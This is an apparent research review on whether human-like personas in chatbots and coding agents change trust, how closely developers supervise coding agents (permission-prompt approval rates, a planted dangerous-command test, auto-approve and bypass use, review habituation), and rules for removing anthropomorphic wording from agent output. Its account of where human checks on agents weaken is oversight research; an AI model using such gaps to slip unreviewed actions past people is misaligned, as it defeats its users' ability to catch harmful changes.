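### Do people entrust more to a human-like chatbot?

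Larger experiments have tested whether human-like design affects trust, though none used coding agents. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o about food and other everyday subjects in 2024. Afterwards, 80% said they would prefer a more human-like AI.

The researchers then recruited 2,400 people from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil for an experiment with four versions of the chatbot, which varied its presentation and sociability separately. The human-like versions had a name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot one, informal language and changes in response speed. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

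On a five-point scale, participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest one, but it seemed no more competent or intelligent to them. Presentation alone added 0.21 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so neither kind of cue seems to have strengthened the other's effect.

To measure trust through behavior, the researchers had participants play a game for money. Each participant started with 100 points, worth $2.50, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many to return. If a participant sent 40 points, the AI received 120. If it then returned 60, the participant finished with 120. Participants gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received.

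Participants sent nearly the same amount to the most human-like version and the plainest (p = 0.97). A high p-value alone doesn't show that an effect is absent, but with about 600 people in each group, a true difference larger than about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. An effect as small as the 0.02 standard deviations calculated in the section on human-like wording would still have been too small to detect.

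The game also differs quite a bit from supervising an agent. Participants had to guess whether the AI would share its points, knowing that it was trying to maximise them. A developer who hands over a bug wants to know whether the agent can fix it, and rarely worries that it will keep something for itself. Neither the game nor a chat about food gave participants much reason to think about the AI's competence.

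Reactions to human-like design seemed to differ by country. It increased Brazilian participants' stated trust and their wish to use the AI again. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no added warmth lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture.

That may be true, but the country results are exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Comparing three human-like versions with the plainest one, on three outcomes in six countries, would take 54 tests, and about three of them would be significant by chance if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers also wrote their analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. A company with developers in São Paulo and Osaka has reason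 to test a persona in both cities, but not yet to choose a separate one for each.

### A name, a photo and a way of writing

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* reports an experiment in which 1,256 people asked a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers separately varied three cues that products often combine: the adviser's name ("bot#156" or "David"), its picture (a computer or a photo of a man) and its style of communication.

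Calling the adviser "David" instead of giving it a code made almost no difference to how human-like it seemed (3.86 versus 3.85 out of 7). Adding a photo raised the rating by 0.20 points, a borderline result, and human-like communication raised it by 0.29. If this holds for coding agents, changing how an agent writes would affect how human-like it seems more than renaming it would.

None of the eight combinations differed significantly in trust. People who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence, but that doesn't mean that one caused the other. Even if seeing the adviser as human-like did increase trust in its competence, the communication style would have raised that trust by only about 0.07 standard deviations, too little for this experiment to detect reliably. The abstract's claim that anthropomorphism reduces perceived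 risk by increasing trust rests on differences between people in how they saw the adviser, not on the differences the researchers created.

### Human-like cues on an agent that explains itself

Coding agents often explain what they did, and a persona might change how people receive the explanation. Li, Deng and colleagues studied personas and explanations together in two experiments (*Trust Formation in AI Delegation*, 2026). According to a review on the website CHI 2026 map, they used static avatars and text explanations in tasks like those a consumer might delegate.

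In an online study with 900 participants, adding human-like cues to an agent that explained itself lowered trust. In a laboratory eye-tracking study with 57 participants, people most trusted the agent that had both explanations and human-like cues. Li and colleagues connect the reversal to how closely people engaged with the agent and attended to its social cues.

A developer might behave like either group. When she is busy, she may only glance at a long explanation and find the friendly face beside it distracting or insincere. When she reviews a risky database change, she may read the explanation carefully, and the same face may then add to her confidence. This is speculation, because both experiments measured trust, not whether people found mistakes.

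The reversal may have causes other than the difference in attention. The setting and the sample changed together, and the laboratory group was small. If it was divided among four versions, as in the online plan, each had about 14 people, and a few unusual participants could have affected the ranking. The laboratory experiment was preregistered, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked out a striking result afterwards but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

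*Delegation of Purchasing Tasks* (Deng, Li and Zhang, 2024) registered what appears to be the online part of the project. The plan was to randomly assign people to an agent with explanations, human-like cues, both or neither, and have them play a trust game with it. If the published experiment followed that plan, the choice of measure can't fully explain why its result differs from that of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who also used a trust game. The explanations are a more likely reason, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants chatted about food and had no explanation to judge.

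The experiment was registered in July 2024, after its listed start in May. The public part of the registration lists the outcomes but contains no prediction that the two features would interfere with each other. The online finding therefore needs replication before anyone uses it as a reason to remove an avatar.

### Handing over the writing

The experiment closest to delegation, reported in *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* (Luther, Mayer and Kimmerle, 2025), is about writing text. It began with a survey of 1,007 people about which writing tasks they would give to an AI. Those who saw AI as more trustworthy and more human-like were willing to delegate more. Perceived intelligence made no difference after controlling for the other perceptions.

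The researchers then had 397 people write personal and professional texts with AI systems that varied in how human-like they were. With a more human-like system, participants sent more prompts and used more of the AI's text, especially in professional tasks. They also rated the system more trustworthy and more intelligent.

This experiment provides the clearest evidence that human-like design can lead people to hand over more work. Unlike most of the others, it measured what participants did with the AI's output. Its relevance to overreliance is less clear, because using more AI text is a mistake only if the text is worse than what the person would have written.

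People might also have used more AI text because they had a longer conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that participants wrote more when the chatbot wrote more, and that this explained the greater engagement with the human-like version. If a human-like writing assistant also leads to longer exchanges, people will have more AI text to choose from, whether or not they trust the assistant. An experimenter could rule this out by giving every participant the same number of AI drafts and varying only the persona.

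Participants tended to underestimate how much of the text the AI wrote, particularly in professional tasks and with the human-like system. If an AI wrote 70% of a report and the user believes it wrote half, she may read the 20% she mistakes for her own as lightly as people read their own writing, though it needs the attention she would give to someone else's.

With a coding agent, any misjudgement would more likely be about who made the decisions. A developer is unlikely to think she typed the code, because the agent writes nearly all of it and the version history can record which changes it made. But after a long conversation with an agent that says "we", she might believe that she chose to apply a discount before tax, when the agent chose it and she didn't object. If a reviewer later asked her about that line, she would answer confidently about a decision that nobody had examined.

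### Assistant, analyst or teammate

Companies often call an AI an "assistant", a title that suggests helpfulness and low rank. *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared it with titles such as "manager", "teacher" and "analyst" in three experiments with about 300 people each. For everyday tasks and tutoring, people were more willing to use the AI with the higher-ranking title. For managing credit, the task they considered most critical, they preferred the assistant.

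Yanit argues that a higher title normally makes an AI seem more human-like and so more competent, but that people facing a serious task look for a helper and resist a machine that seems to outrank them. However, the evidence for this reversal comes from a single high-stakes scenario, money management. That differs from tutoring in many ways besides its importance, so importance may not have caused the change.

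For coding agents, the result would mean developers are more willing to give a small styling change to a "senior engineer" and a payment system to an "assistant". But willingness to use an agent is only an intention, and doesn't establish how closely people check its work. A developer might choose the assistant for the payment system because the modest title reminds her that she is still in charge, and then read every line of its code.

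The way a company describes the whole product may matter less than critics fear. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which 954 people read descriptions of fictitious AI systems in either human-like or plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the type of product combined with the kind of human trait in the description. The participants only read about the systems, whereas someone who has worked with an agent for a week has much better evidence than its description.

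Calling the agent a "teammate" is also unlikely to have much effect alone. *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, a Journal of Management Studies summary of research on AI teammates, reports that a sense of the AI's social presence affects people's motivation to contribute, partly through their willingness to depend on others. Simple human-like features weren't enough to produce this, and familiarity with AI strengthened the effects. Developers might check the agent's work less because they are willing to depend on it, or review it more carefully because they feel more motivated to contribute.

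### Why the results disagree

The experiments used the word "human-like" for different things, and then measured different responses to them.

| Study | Task | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Refactoring code | Personality instructions | Trust ratings | No significant difference |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Everyday chat | Name, emoji, tone, warmth | Money entrusted | No overall difference |
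| *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* | Investment advice | Name, photo, communication style | Trust ratings | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues, online | Consumer-like tasks | Human-like cues and explanations | Trust | Lower when human-like cues accompanied explanations |
| Li and colleagues, laboratory | Consumer-like tasks | Human-like cues and explanations | Trust | Highest with both |
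| Luther and colleagues | Writing | Human-like design | Use of AI text | Higher with human-like design |
| Yanit | Imagined services | Job title | Willingness to use | Depended on the task |

The results may conflict partly because the cues didn't always make the AI seem more capable. Luther and colleagues' human-like system seemed more intelligent, and people used more of its text. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot seemed more human-like but no more competent, and people entrusted no more money to it. This fits the earlier finding that trust in an AI's competence predicted people's decisions but its warmth didn't. The explanation is still a guess based on only two experiments. The survey by Luther and colleagues also counts against it, because perceived intelligence didn't predict willingness to delegate.

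A persona's effect also depends on the task. Someone writing a report benefits from every usable sentence, so a pleasant assistant can change how much of its text they use without changing their opinion of it. Sending money in a game is a single decision with an obvious risk. When people delegate to a coding agent, accepting another small edit is like using another sentence, while letting the agent change a live database is closer to sending money. If a persona affects delegation at all, it probably does so mainly through small edits.

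Most of these experiments also involved a single session with an unfamiliar AI. A 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reports that changing how human-like an AI is has no clear causal effect on trust in controlled settings, but it allows for a gradual influence over longer use. The influence could also fade if people respond socially to technology only while it is new. Even after a developer stops noticing that her agent sounds sure of itself, the personality in its instruction file could still matter, because the same lines may lead the agent to take the initiative and suggest fewer checks.

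## How closely developers check coding agents in practice

Developers at work use the same agent for months, on code they will have to maintain. Companies and researchers have begun to publish records of what these developers approve, reject and interrupt. Developers accept much of what the agent does with little checking, and several of the likely reasons are unrelated to how the agent talks.

### Permission prompts and plans

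When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. It interpreted the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, but acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

People may well pay more attention to plans, but the gap doesn't prove it, because a plan combines many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions and rejects any plan that contains one of them. If each plan contains 16 independent decisions, she will reject 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%, of plans without examining each decision any more closely.

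Sending a plan back is also a normal way to edit it. A developer may reject a plan because she wants the new code in a different file, whereas few people care how an agent lists a folder's contents. The 39% therefore includes plans rejected over preferences as well as mistakes. Even so, a plan gives the user something to disagree with, which most single commands don't.

The 97% also excludes actions that ran without a prompt because users had switched prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow almost anything, for example by letting the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If those actions were counted too, the share that users let through would probably be higher than 97%.

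### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic also ran an experiment to find out what users miss, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

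Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most of those who didn't stop the command probably hadn't read it, since the danger was clear from the text.

The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of what developers catch at work, and it could be too low or too high. In the earlier checking example, reading is worthwhile only if a missed error would do harm, and a deleted file in someone else's test environment does the tester none. Developers might be more careful with their own database. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result to argue that an automated check should replace most prompts.

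The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, in which people respond less to something as it keeps recurring without consequence. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start, since they would have reached 50 prompts sooner.

Some of the decline may also be reasonable inference. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones. That is 14% after 5 prompts and 2% after 50, so a user who reasons this way has grounds to relax. The user still has reason to keep reading, because reading a prompt takes a few seconds, while a 2% chance of a dangerous command that would take 200 minutes to undo is an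 expected loss of 4 minutes.

Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily read approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the diff, so reviewing the code may not reveal the damage.

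Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers check more closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness is unlikely to make people careless, so a factor the survey didn't measure, such as the kind of work they do, may explain both their awareness and their lack of close review.

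The developers were somewhat more careful when more was at stake. While 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, only 21% did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. Those who inspected diffs were also less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. These findings are self-reported, and people may not notice how often they approve requests without reading them.

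### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users' habits changed with experience using Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

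Both can be true because approving and interrupting happen at different moments. Suppose an agent makes ten edits and the sixth is to the wrong file. A new user who is asked to approve each edit rejects the sixth, so she has no need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned on auto-approve sees the wrong file name scroll past and presses the stop key. Both users caught the mistake, but only the experienced user's response is counted as an interruption.

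This change of method may not explain the whole rise. Suppose users interrupt manually approved sessions at one fixed rate and auto-approved sessions at another. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of auto-approved sessions grows from 20% to 40%, those rates would have to be 1% and 21%, respectively. Anthropic doesn't report them separately, but a gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also interrupt more within each kind of session.

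Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It also mentions two other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings at the time required new users to approve each action.

Another possibility is that the most experienced users were different from the start. The analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have liked auto-approve from their first week.

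Interruptions don't always mean the user was scrutinizing the agent's work, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. As with approvals, nobody knows how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

Fewer interventions can mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In a separate analysis, Anthropic also found that the more users knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Someone who understands a payment system can write a precise request and quickly see whether the result is right, so she can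 delegate more without trusting the agent more.

Developers also differ in ways that the task doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The rest reflects how individuals vary from one activity to another, along with measurement error. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

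### What users object to in real sessions

Anthropic's figures come from its own product, but independent researchers have also collected records of real use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. A language model labelled each user message as pushback if the user was correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

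In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of turns. They interrupted in about 4.5%, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Together with Anthropic's figures, this gives a rough picture of when users object:

| Moment | Form of objection | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Before a single action | Rejecting a permission prompt | 3% of prompts |
| Before the work starts | Rejecting a plan | 39% of plans |
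| While the agent works | Interrupting | 5% to 9% of turns |
| After the agent reports back | Correcting, rejecting or reporting a failure | 45.7% of turns |

The rows count different things and come from different groups of users, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But users object far more often to a whole plan or a finished piece of work than to a single command. Another sign of this is that the command Claude Code uses to present a finished plan makes up only 0.1% of all the agent's tool calls in the logs, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of those interruptions may be rejected plans.

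The 45.7% figure has several limitations. Baumann and colleagues counted a change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as a correction even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The model that labelled the messages agreed with human judges in 79 of 100 test cases about whether a message was pushback. The developers were early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of sessions came from the project of the company that makes it. If a developer gave up on a session and threw away all the code, the log usually didn't reach the dataset.

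Developers can push back on a coding agent's work without reading any code. For example, a developer building an online shop can open the checkout page, see the wrong price and complain. This check is useful, but it catches only faults visible on the page.

Baumann and colleagues used the term "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the user saved to the project. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 where people wrote it alone. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server doesn't change how the page looks, so a user who checks only the page will miss it.

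Users also kept more of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, 65.0% of lines compared with 55.9% in shared ones. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny. The vulnerability counts are only weak evidence of less scrutiny, because vibe coders may work on different kinds of projects, and a third of the vulnerabilities the scanner found were violations of a single rule about how projects refer to outside tools.

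### When agent code reaches a reviewer

Pull requests provide a longer record of checking, because reviewers' comments and decisions stay on the project's page. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with these requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most.

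Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The typical agent request didn't get smaller either. Reviewers may have become habituated to agent requests, or they and the people who run the agents may have learned to work together, so that the requests deserved approval more often and needed fewer comments. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it counted approvals without measuring how many were of faulty code.

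Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, reached a different conclusion by adding a comparison group. The study followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents, along with 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

The comparison subtracts the change in projects without agents from the change in projects with them. If approval rose from 70% to 80% in projects with agents and from 71% to 80% elsewhere, 9 of the 10 points would probably have occurred without agents. On this reasoning, Awan attributes the looser reviews to wider changes in software development. Agents were associated with slightly more testing and with pull-request descriptions that were 76.8% longer. Agents often write these descriptions, so the added length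 isn't necessarily a sign of diligence.

The comparison group may have used AI too, since developers in projects with no visible agent activity can still use a chatbot to write or review code. If many did, AI could have caused the trend in both groups, and subtracting one group's trend from the other's would hide its effect.

The two studies can also both be right. *Habituation at the Gate* looked at agents' and people's requests separately and found that reviewers became easier on agents' requests and harder on people's. When the two are combined, these reviewers may show about the same overall change as reviewers in projects without agents.

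Workload is another likely cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in the open-source projects of AI organizations, the median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell by about half. If both figures applied to the same projects, reviewers would still have written about 40% more comments in total. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code.

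Automation can also displace human checking when it isn't conversational. GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's tests whenever someone proposes a change. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that people reviewed test code less after two data-processing projects, Pandas and Spark, adopted it. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in those projects may have contributed. A friendly register can't explain the decline, though, because GitHub Actions has no personality.

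### What reviewers say they look for

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI-written code than these records suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI, and 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
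|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behavior are what most often satisfies them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| The size of the change affects their initial trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |

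The reviewers said they ran and inspected tests more often for AI-written code, even though fewer of them were satisfied when the tests passed. These findings are consistent because a reviewer can learn from a test without treating a pass as proof, and an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code.

Reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took, with 1 taking the most. Understanding a change's purpose from its description had an average rank of 3.0 for human-written pull requests and 4.0 for AI-written ones, while running the code moved up about one place. One reviewer wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." If reviewers work this way, an agent's confident tone should influence them less than it influences the developer who reads its report in the terminal.

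But developers may not work the way they say they do. In the medical experiment described earlier, people said they had used linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on them. Rahman and colleagues also asked reviewers what makes AI-written pull requests harder to approve, which invites them to name difficulties.

Records of merged code suggest less strict checking. Studies summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion per line. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding share for human-written requests was 21.5%.

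That is a problem if the developer counts as the author, because then nobody independent checked the change. If she instead counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, agents' requests receive more independent review than people's do. She would in effect be an independent reviewer if she read the diff as carefully as she would read a colleague's, but we can't tell from the merge record whether she did.

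### Why none of these records isolates wording

The evidence for habituation is strongest for permission prompts, where testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. The evidence is weaker for pull requests, because growing leniency could reflect better code or an industry-wide trend. Experience seems to change how people supervise agents at least as much as how much they supervise them. Users also object more to decisions that are big enough to disagree with.

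None of these studies varied how the agent spoke while holding everything else constant. SWE-chat covers eight widely used agents, whose styles presumably differ, but the agents also differ in ability, default settings and the people who choose them. A company can compare its users before and after an update that changes the agent's tone, but such updates usually change the quality of the code too.

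Larger and smaller decisions are also worded differently, which makes the effects of size and wording hard to separate. Permission prompts are often little more than a command and a request for approval, while plans and reports are full of the agent's own prose. Yet users question the plans and readily approve the prompts, the opposite of what one would expect if conversational wording were the main reason people don't check. Plans also contain more to object to and come up less often, so this doesn't show that prose makes people more careful, but it does suggest that any effect of wording is small compared with those differences.

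An experiment by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether it matters who seems to be speaking. It asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes and varied whether the changes were labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. In earlier studies, people accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, or checked AI-written code more when they knew where it came from. A label doesn't determine register, though, since an AI can write "I've fixed the bug" or "Applied patch to line 42" under the same label.

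The two-register experiment sketched earlier could use Anthropic's planted command. If 13.6% of testers with a tool-like agent stopped the command and only 10% of those with a colleague-like agent did, the experiment would need about 1,260 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is well over twice as many testers in total as Anthropic hired. The dangerous command should also come early in the session, because only about 5% of testers stopped it after 50 prompts, which leaves little checking for a friendlier register to reduce.

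## Removing human-like language from agent output

The instruction file that gives a coding agent a personality can also remove most of it. Miller wrote seven rules to do this and tested them on programming questions. The rules removed almost all of the human-like wording, but they also cut the text by half. Nobody has measured whether developers check an agent's work more closely as a result.

### Seven rules in a text file

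Miller read through ordinary model output, noted the constructions that made it sound like a person speaking, and wrote a rule against each kind. The rules go into Claude Code's instruction file, after a short description of the model as a "stateless text-processing function" without identity, preferences or feelings.

The table applies all seven rules to a hypothetical report on the discount bug. Each column, read downwards, is a complete report.

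| Rule | Colleague-like report | Rewritten report |
|---|---|---|
| No social pleasantries | Hi! Happy to help with this. | (nothing) |
| No conversational framing | So the issue is that reloading the page runs the discount code again. | Reloading the page runs the discount code again. |
| No implied continuity | As mentioned earlier, the code is in discount.py. | The code is in discount.py. |
| No first person | I've changed line 42 so the discount applies once. | Line 42 changed: discount applies once. |
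| No hedging | It seems like this fixes the reload case. | Reload case: unverified. |
| No affect (words that imply emotion) | Unfortunately, one checkout test still fails. | One checkout test fails. |
| No preference | It would be better to store the total on the server. | Storing the total on the server: survives reloads, adds a database write. |

Most of the rewrites only delete words, but two add information. The rule on hedging requires the agent to describe the state of the evidence, with words such as "unverified" or "unknown". The rule on preference requires it to give the trade-offs instead of a recommendation.

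Instructions like these make the unwanted wording less likely but can't rule it out. Miller therefore backs them up with a script that scans the output for forbidden words and with user corrections that the agent keeps for later sessions.

### What the test measured

Miller wrote 30 programming tasks, five each in error diagnosis, code review, refactoring, architecture, debugging and explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered each task, received a short follow-up such as "Right. What about edge cases?", and answered again. It did this 13 times per task with the seven rules as its only standing instructions and 13 times with none, for a total of 780 conversations. A program then removed the code blocks and searched the remaining text for 82 patterns, such as "I", "unfortunately" and "happy to help".

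| Kind of marker | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 735 | 1 |
| Conversational framing | 178 | 2 |
| Affect | 119 | 0 |
| Hedging | 116 | 23 |
| Social pleasantries | 78 | 0 |
| Implied continuity | 4 | 6 |
| Preference | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 1,233 | 33 |

Of the 390 conversations under the rules, 363 contained no markers. The hedges that remained were phrases like "could be shorter", which describe code and don't express doubt. The program can't distinguish these phrases from real hedges, so its counts are a little noisy in both conditions.

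Mean conversation length fell from 528 words to 267, which would by itself reduce the number of markers. But at the original rate per word, the shorter conversations would still have contained about 620 markers.

The test therefore shows that this model follows the rules, but it couldn't show much more, because the program counts uses of "I", which the rules forbid. The experiment also didn't compare the rules with a simpler instruction such as "Be brief", which might have removed many of the greetings and asides by itself. Miller's conversations had only two turns and no tools, whereas a working coding agent has long instructions from its developer and reports its progress between steps.

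### Scoring text by its pronouns

Word lists miss text that sounds human without using any of the listed words, so Miller also used the score from *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), which measures how human a text makes a technology sound.

To score the sentence "The agent understands the bug", a program hides the subject, leaving "___ understands the bug". A language model trained to fill gaps then estimates how likely each possible word is. The program adds up the probabilities of human pronouns such as "he" and "she", does the same for non-human ones such as "it", and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

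AnthroScore = ln(P(human pronouns) ÷ P(non-human pronouns))

If the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means both are equally likely. A text's score is the average over its sentences.

To validate the score, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the results, and the sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. Researchers have mainly used AnthroScore to study how people write about technology. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a modified version and found that by December 2024, 48% of abstracts that mentioned language models contained human-like framing, up from just over 40% in January 2023.

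An agent writes its own reports, so they seldom contain a phrase like "the agent" to hide. Miller instead hid the first "I" or other first-person pronoun in each sentence. If a sentence had none, Miller put "The" and a blank in front of it, so "Tests pass" became "The ___ Tests pass". The average score was −0.96 without the rules and −1.94 with them.

Miller acknowledges that the added blank lowers scores, and that 99% of sentences received one under the rules, compared with 77% without them. Suppose that in both conditions, sentences with an added blank averaged −1.98 and sentences with a first-person pronoun averaged +2.47. The overall averages would then match Miller's results, −1.94 with the rules and −0.96 without them, even if the rules had changed only the number of sentences containing "I". The score may therefore largely reflect the pronoun count rather than provide separate evidence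 for the same effect.

A newer measure suits agent reports better because it doesn't need a subject to hide. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, compared how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said":

HumT = ln(P(text after "He said" or "She said") ÷ P(text after "It said"))

HumT gives "Hello!" a positive score and a line of code a negative one. But it uses only the first 300 characters, so an apology or a warning near the end of a long report wouldn't affect the score.

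*Humanizing Machines* (2025) recommends both measures to designers deciding how much human-like language to use. The measures help confirm that two versions of a report differ in register. They don't show whether a report is true or complete, since "All tests passed" and "No tests ran" could score about the same.

### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from datasets in which people had chosen between AI responses. On average, people chose the less human-like response, including for programming questions. The differences were small, at most about 4% in any dataset, and for greetings people tended to choose the more human-like response.

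The researchers then used 500 such pairs of responses, in which people had preferred the less human-like one, to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. Their method, which they call DumT, makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Training lowered the model's HumT scores. Annotators preferred its responses for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the plainer responses "less wordy", while others liked the original because it was friendlier.

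The trained model also did better on standard tests of reasoning and safety but worse on ordinary chat. The gain in reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because in one of the mathematics tests the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A model could therefore improve its score simply by favoring answers without "I".

Users of Claude Code or Codex can't do this kind of training because they don't have access to the model itself. Their practical option is to add a few lines to an instruction file.

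One HumT result complicates the case for plain wording. Text that scored as more human-like also scored as warmer (a correlation of 0.45) and much lower in status (−0.80), meaning that it fitted "He pleaded" better than "He commanded". The same language model produced all these scores, so the correlations may partly reflect how it uses verbs of speaking. But if readers perceive the same difference in status, a developer could find a plain report more authoritative than a friendly one, and question it less.

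### A longer list of edits

Miller's rules cover only some of the ways to make text less human-like. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 kinds of edit, drawn from a review of 20 papers and a July 2024 study that asked 350 US crowdworkers to mark what seemed human-like in AI-generated texts and rewrite it. Fifteen of the 28 came only from the crowdworkers.

Most of Miller's rules delete something, and the inventory contains similar deletions. It also contains additions, such as references to sources and statements of what the system can't do. For someone supervising a coding agent, it matters a great deal which edits the agent applies:

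| Edit in the inventory | What it could do to a coding agent's report |
|---|---|
| Remove information nobody asked for | Delete "The reload case is untested." |
| Remove the system's evaluations of itself | Delete "I can't open the live site." |
| Remove customer-service language | Delete "Happy to help!" |
| Add references to sources | Add the location of the test output |
| Add a disclosure of limitations | Add "No access to the live site." |

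These examples are hypothetical, but they show why "less human-like" is a poor goal by itself. The first two edits remove reasons to check, the third changes nothing of substance, and the last two help the developer decide what to check.

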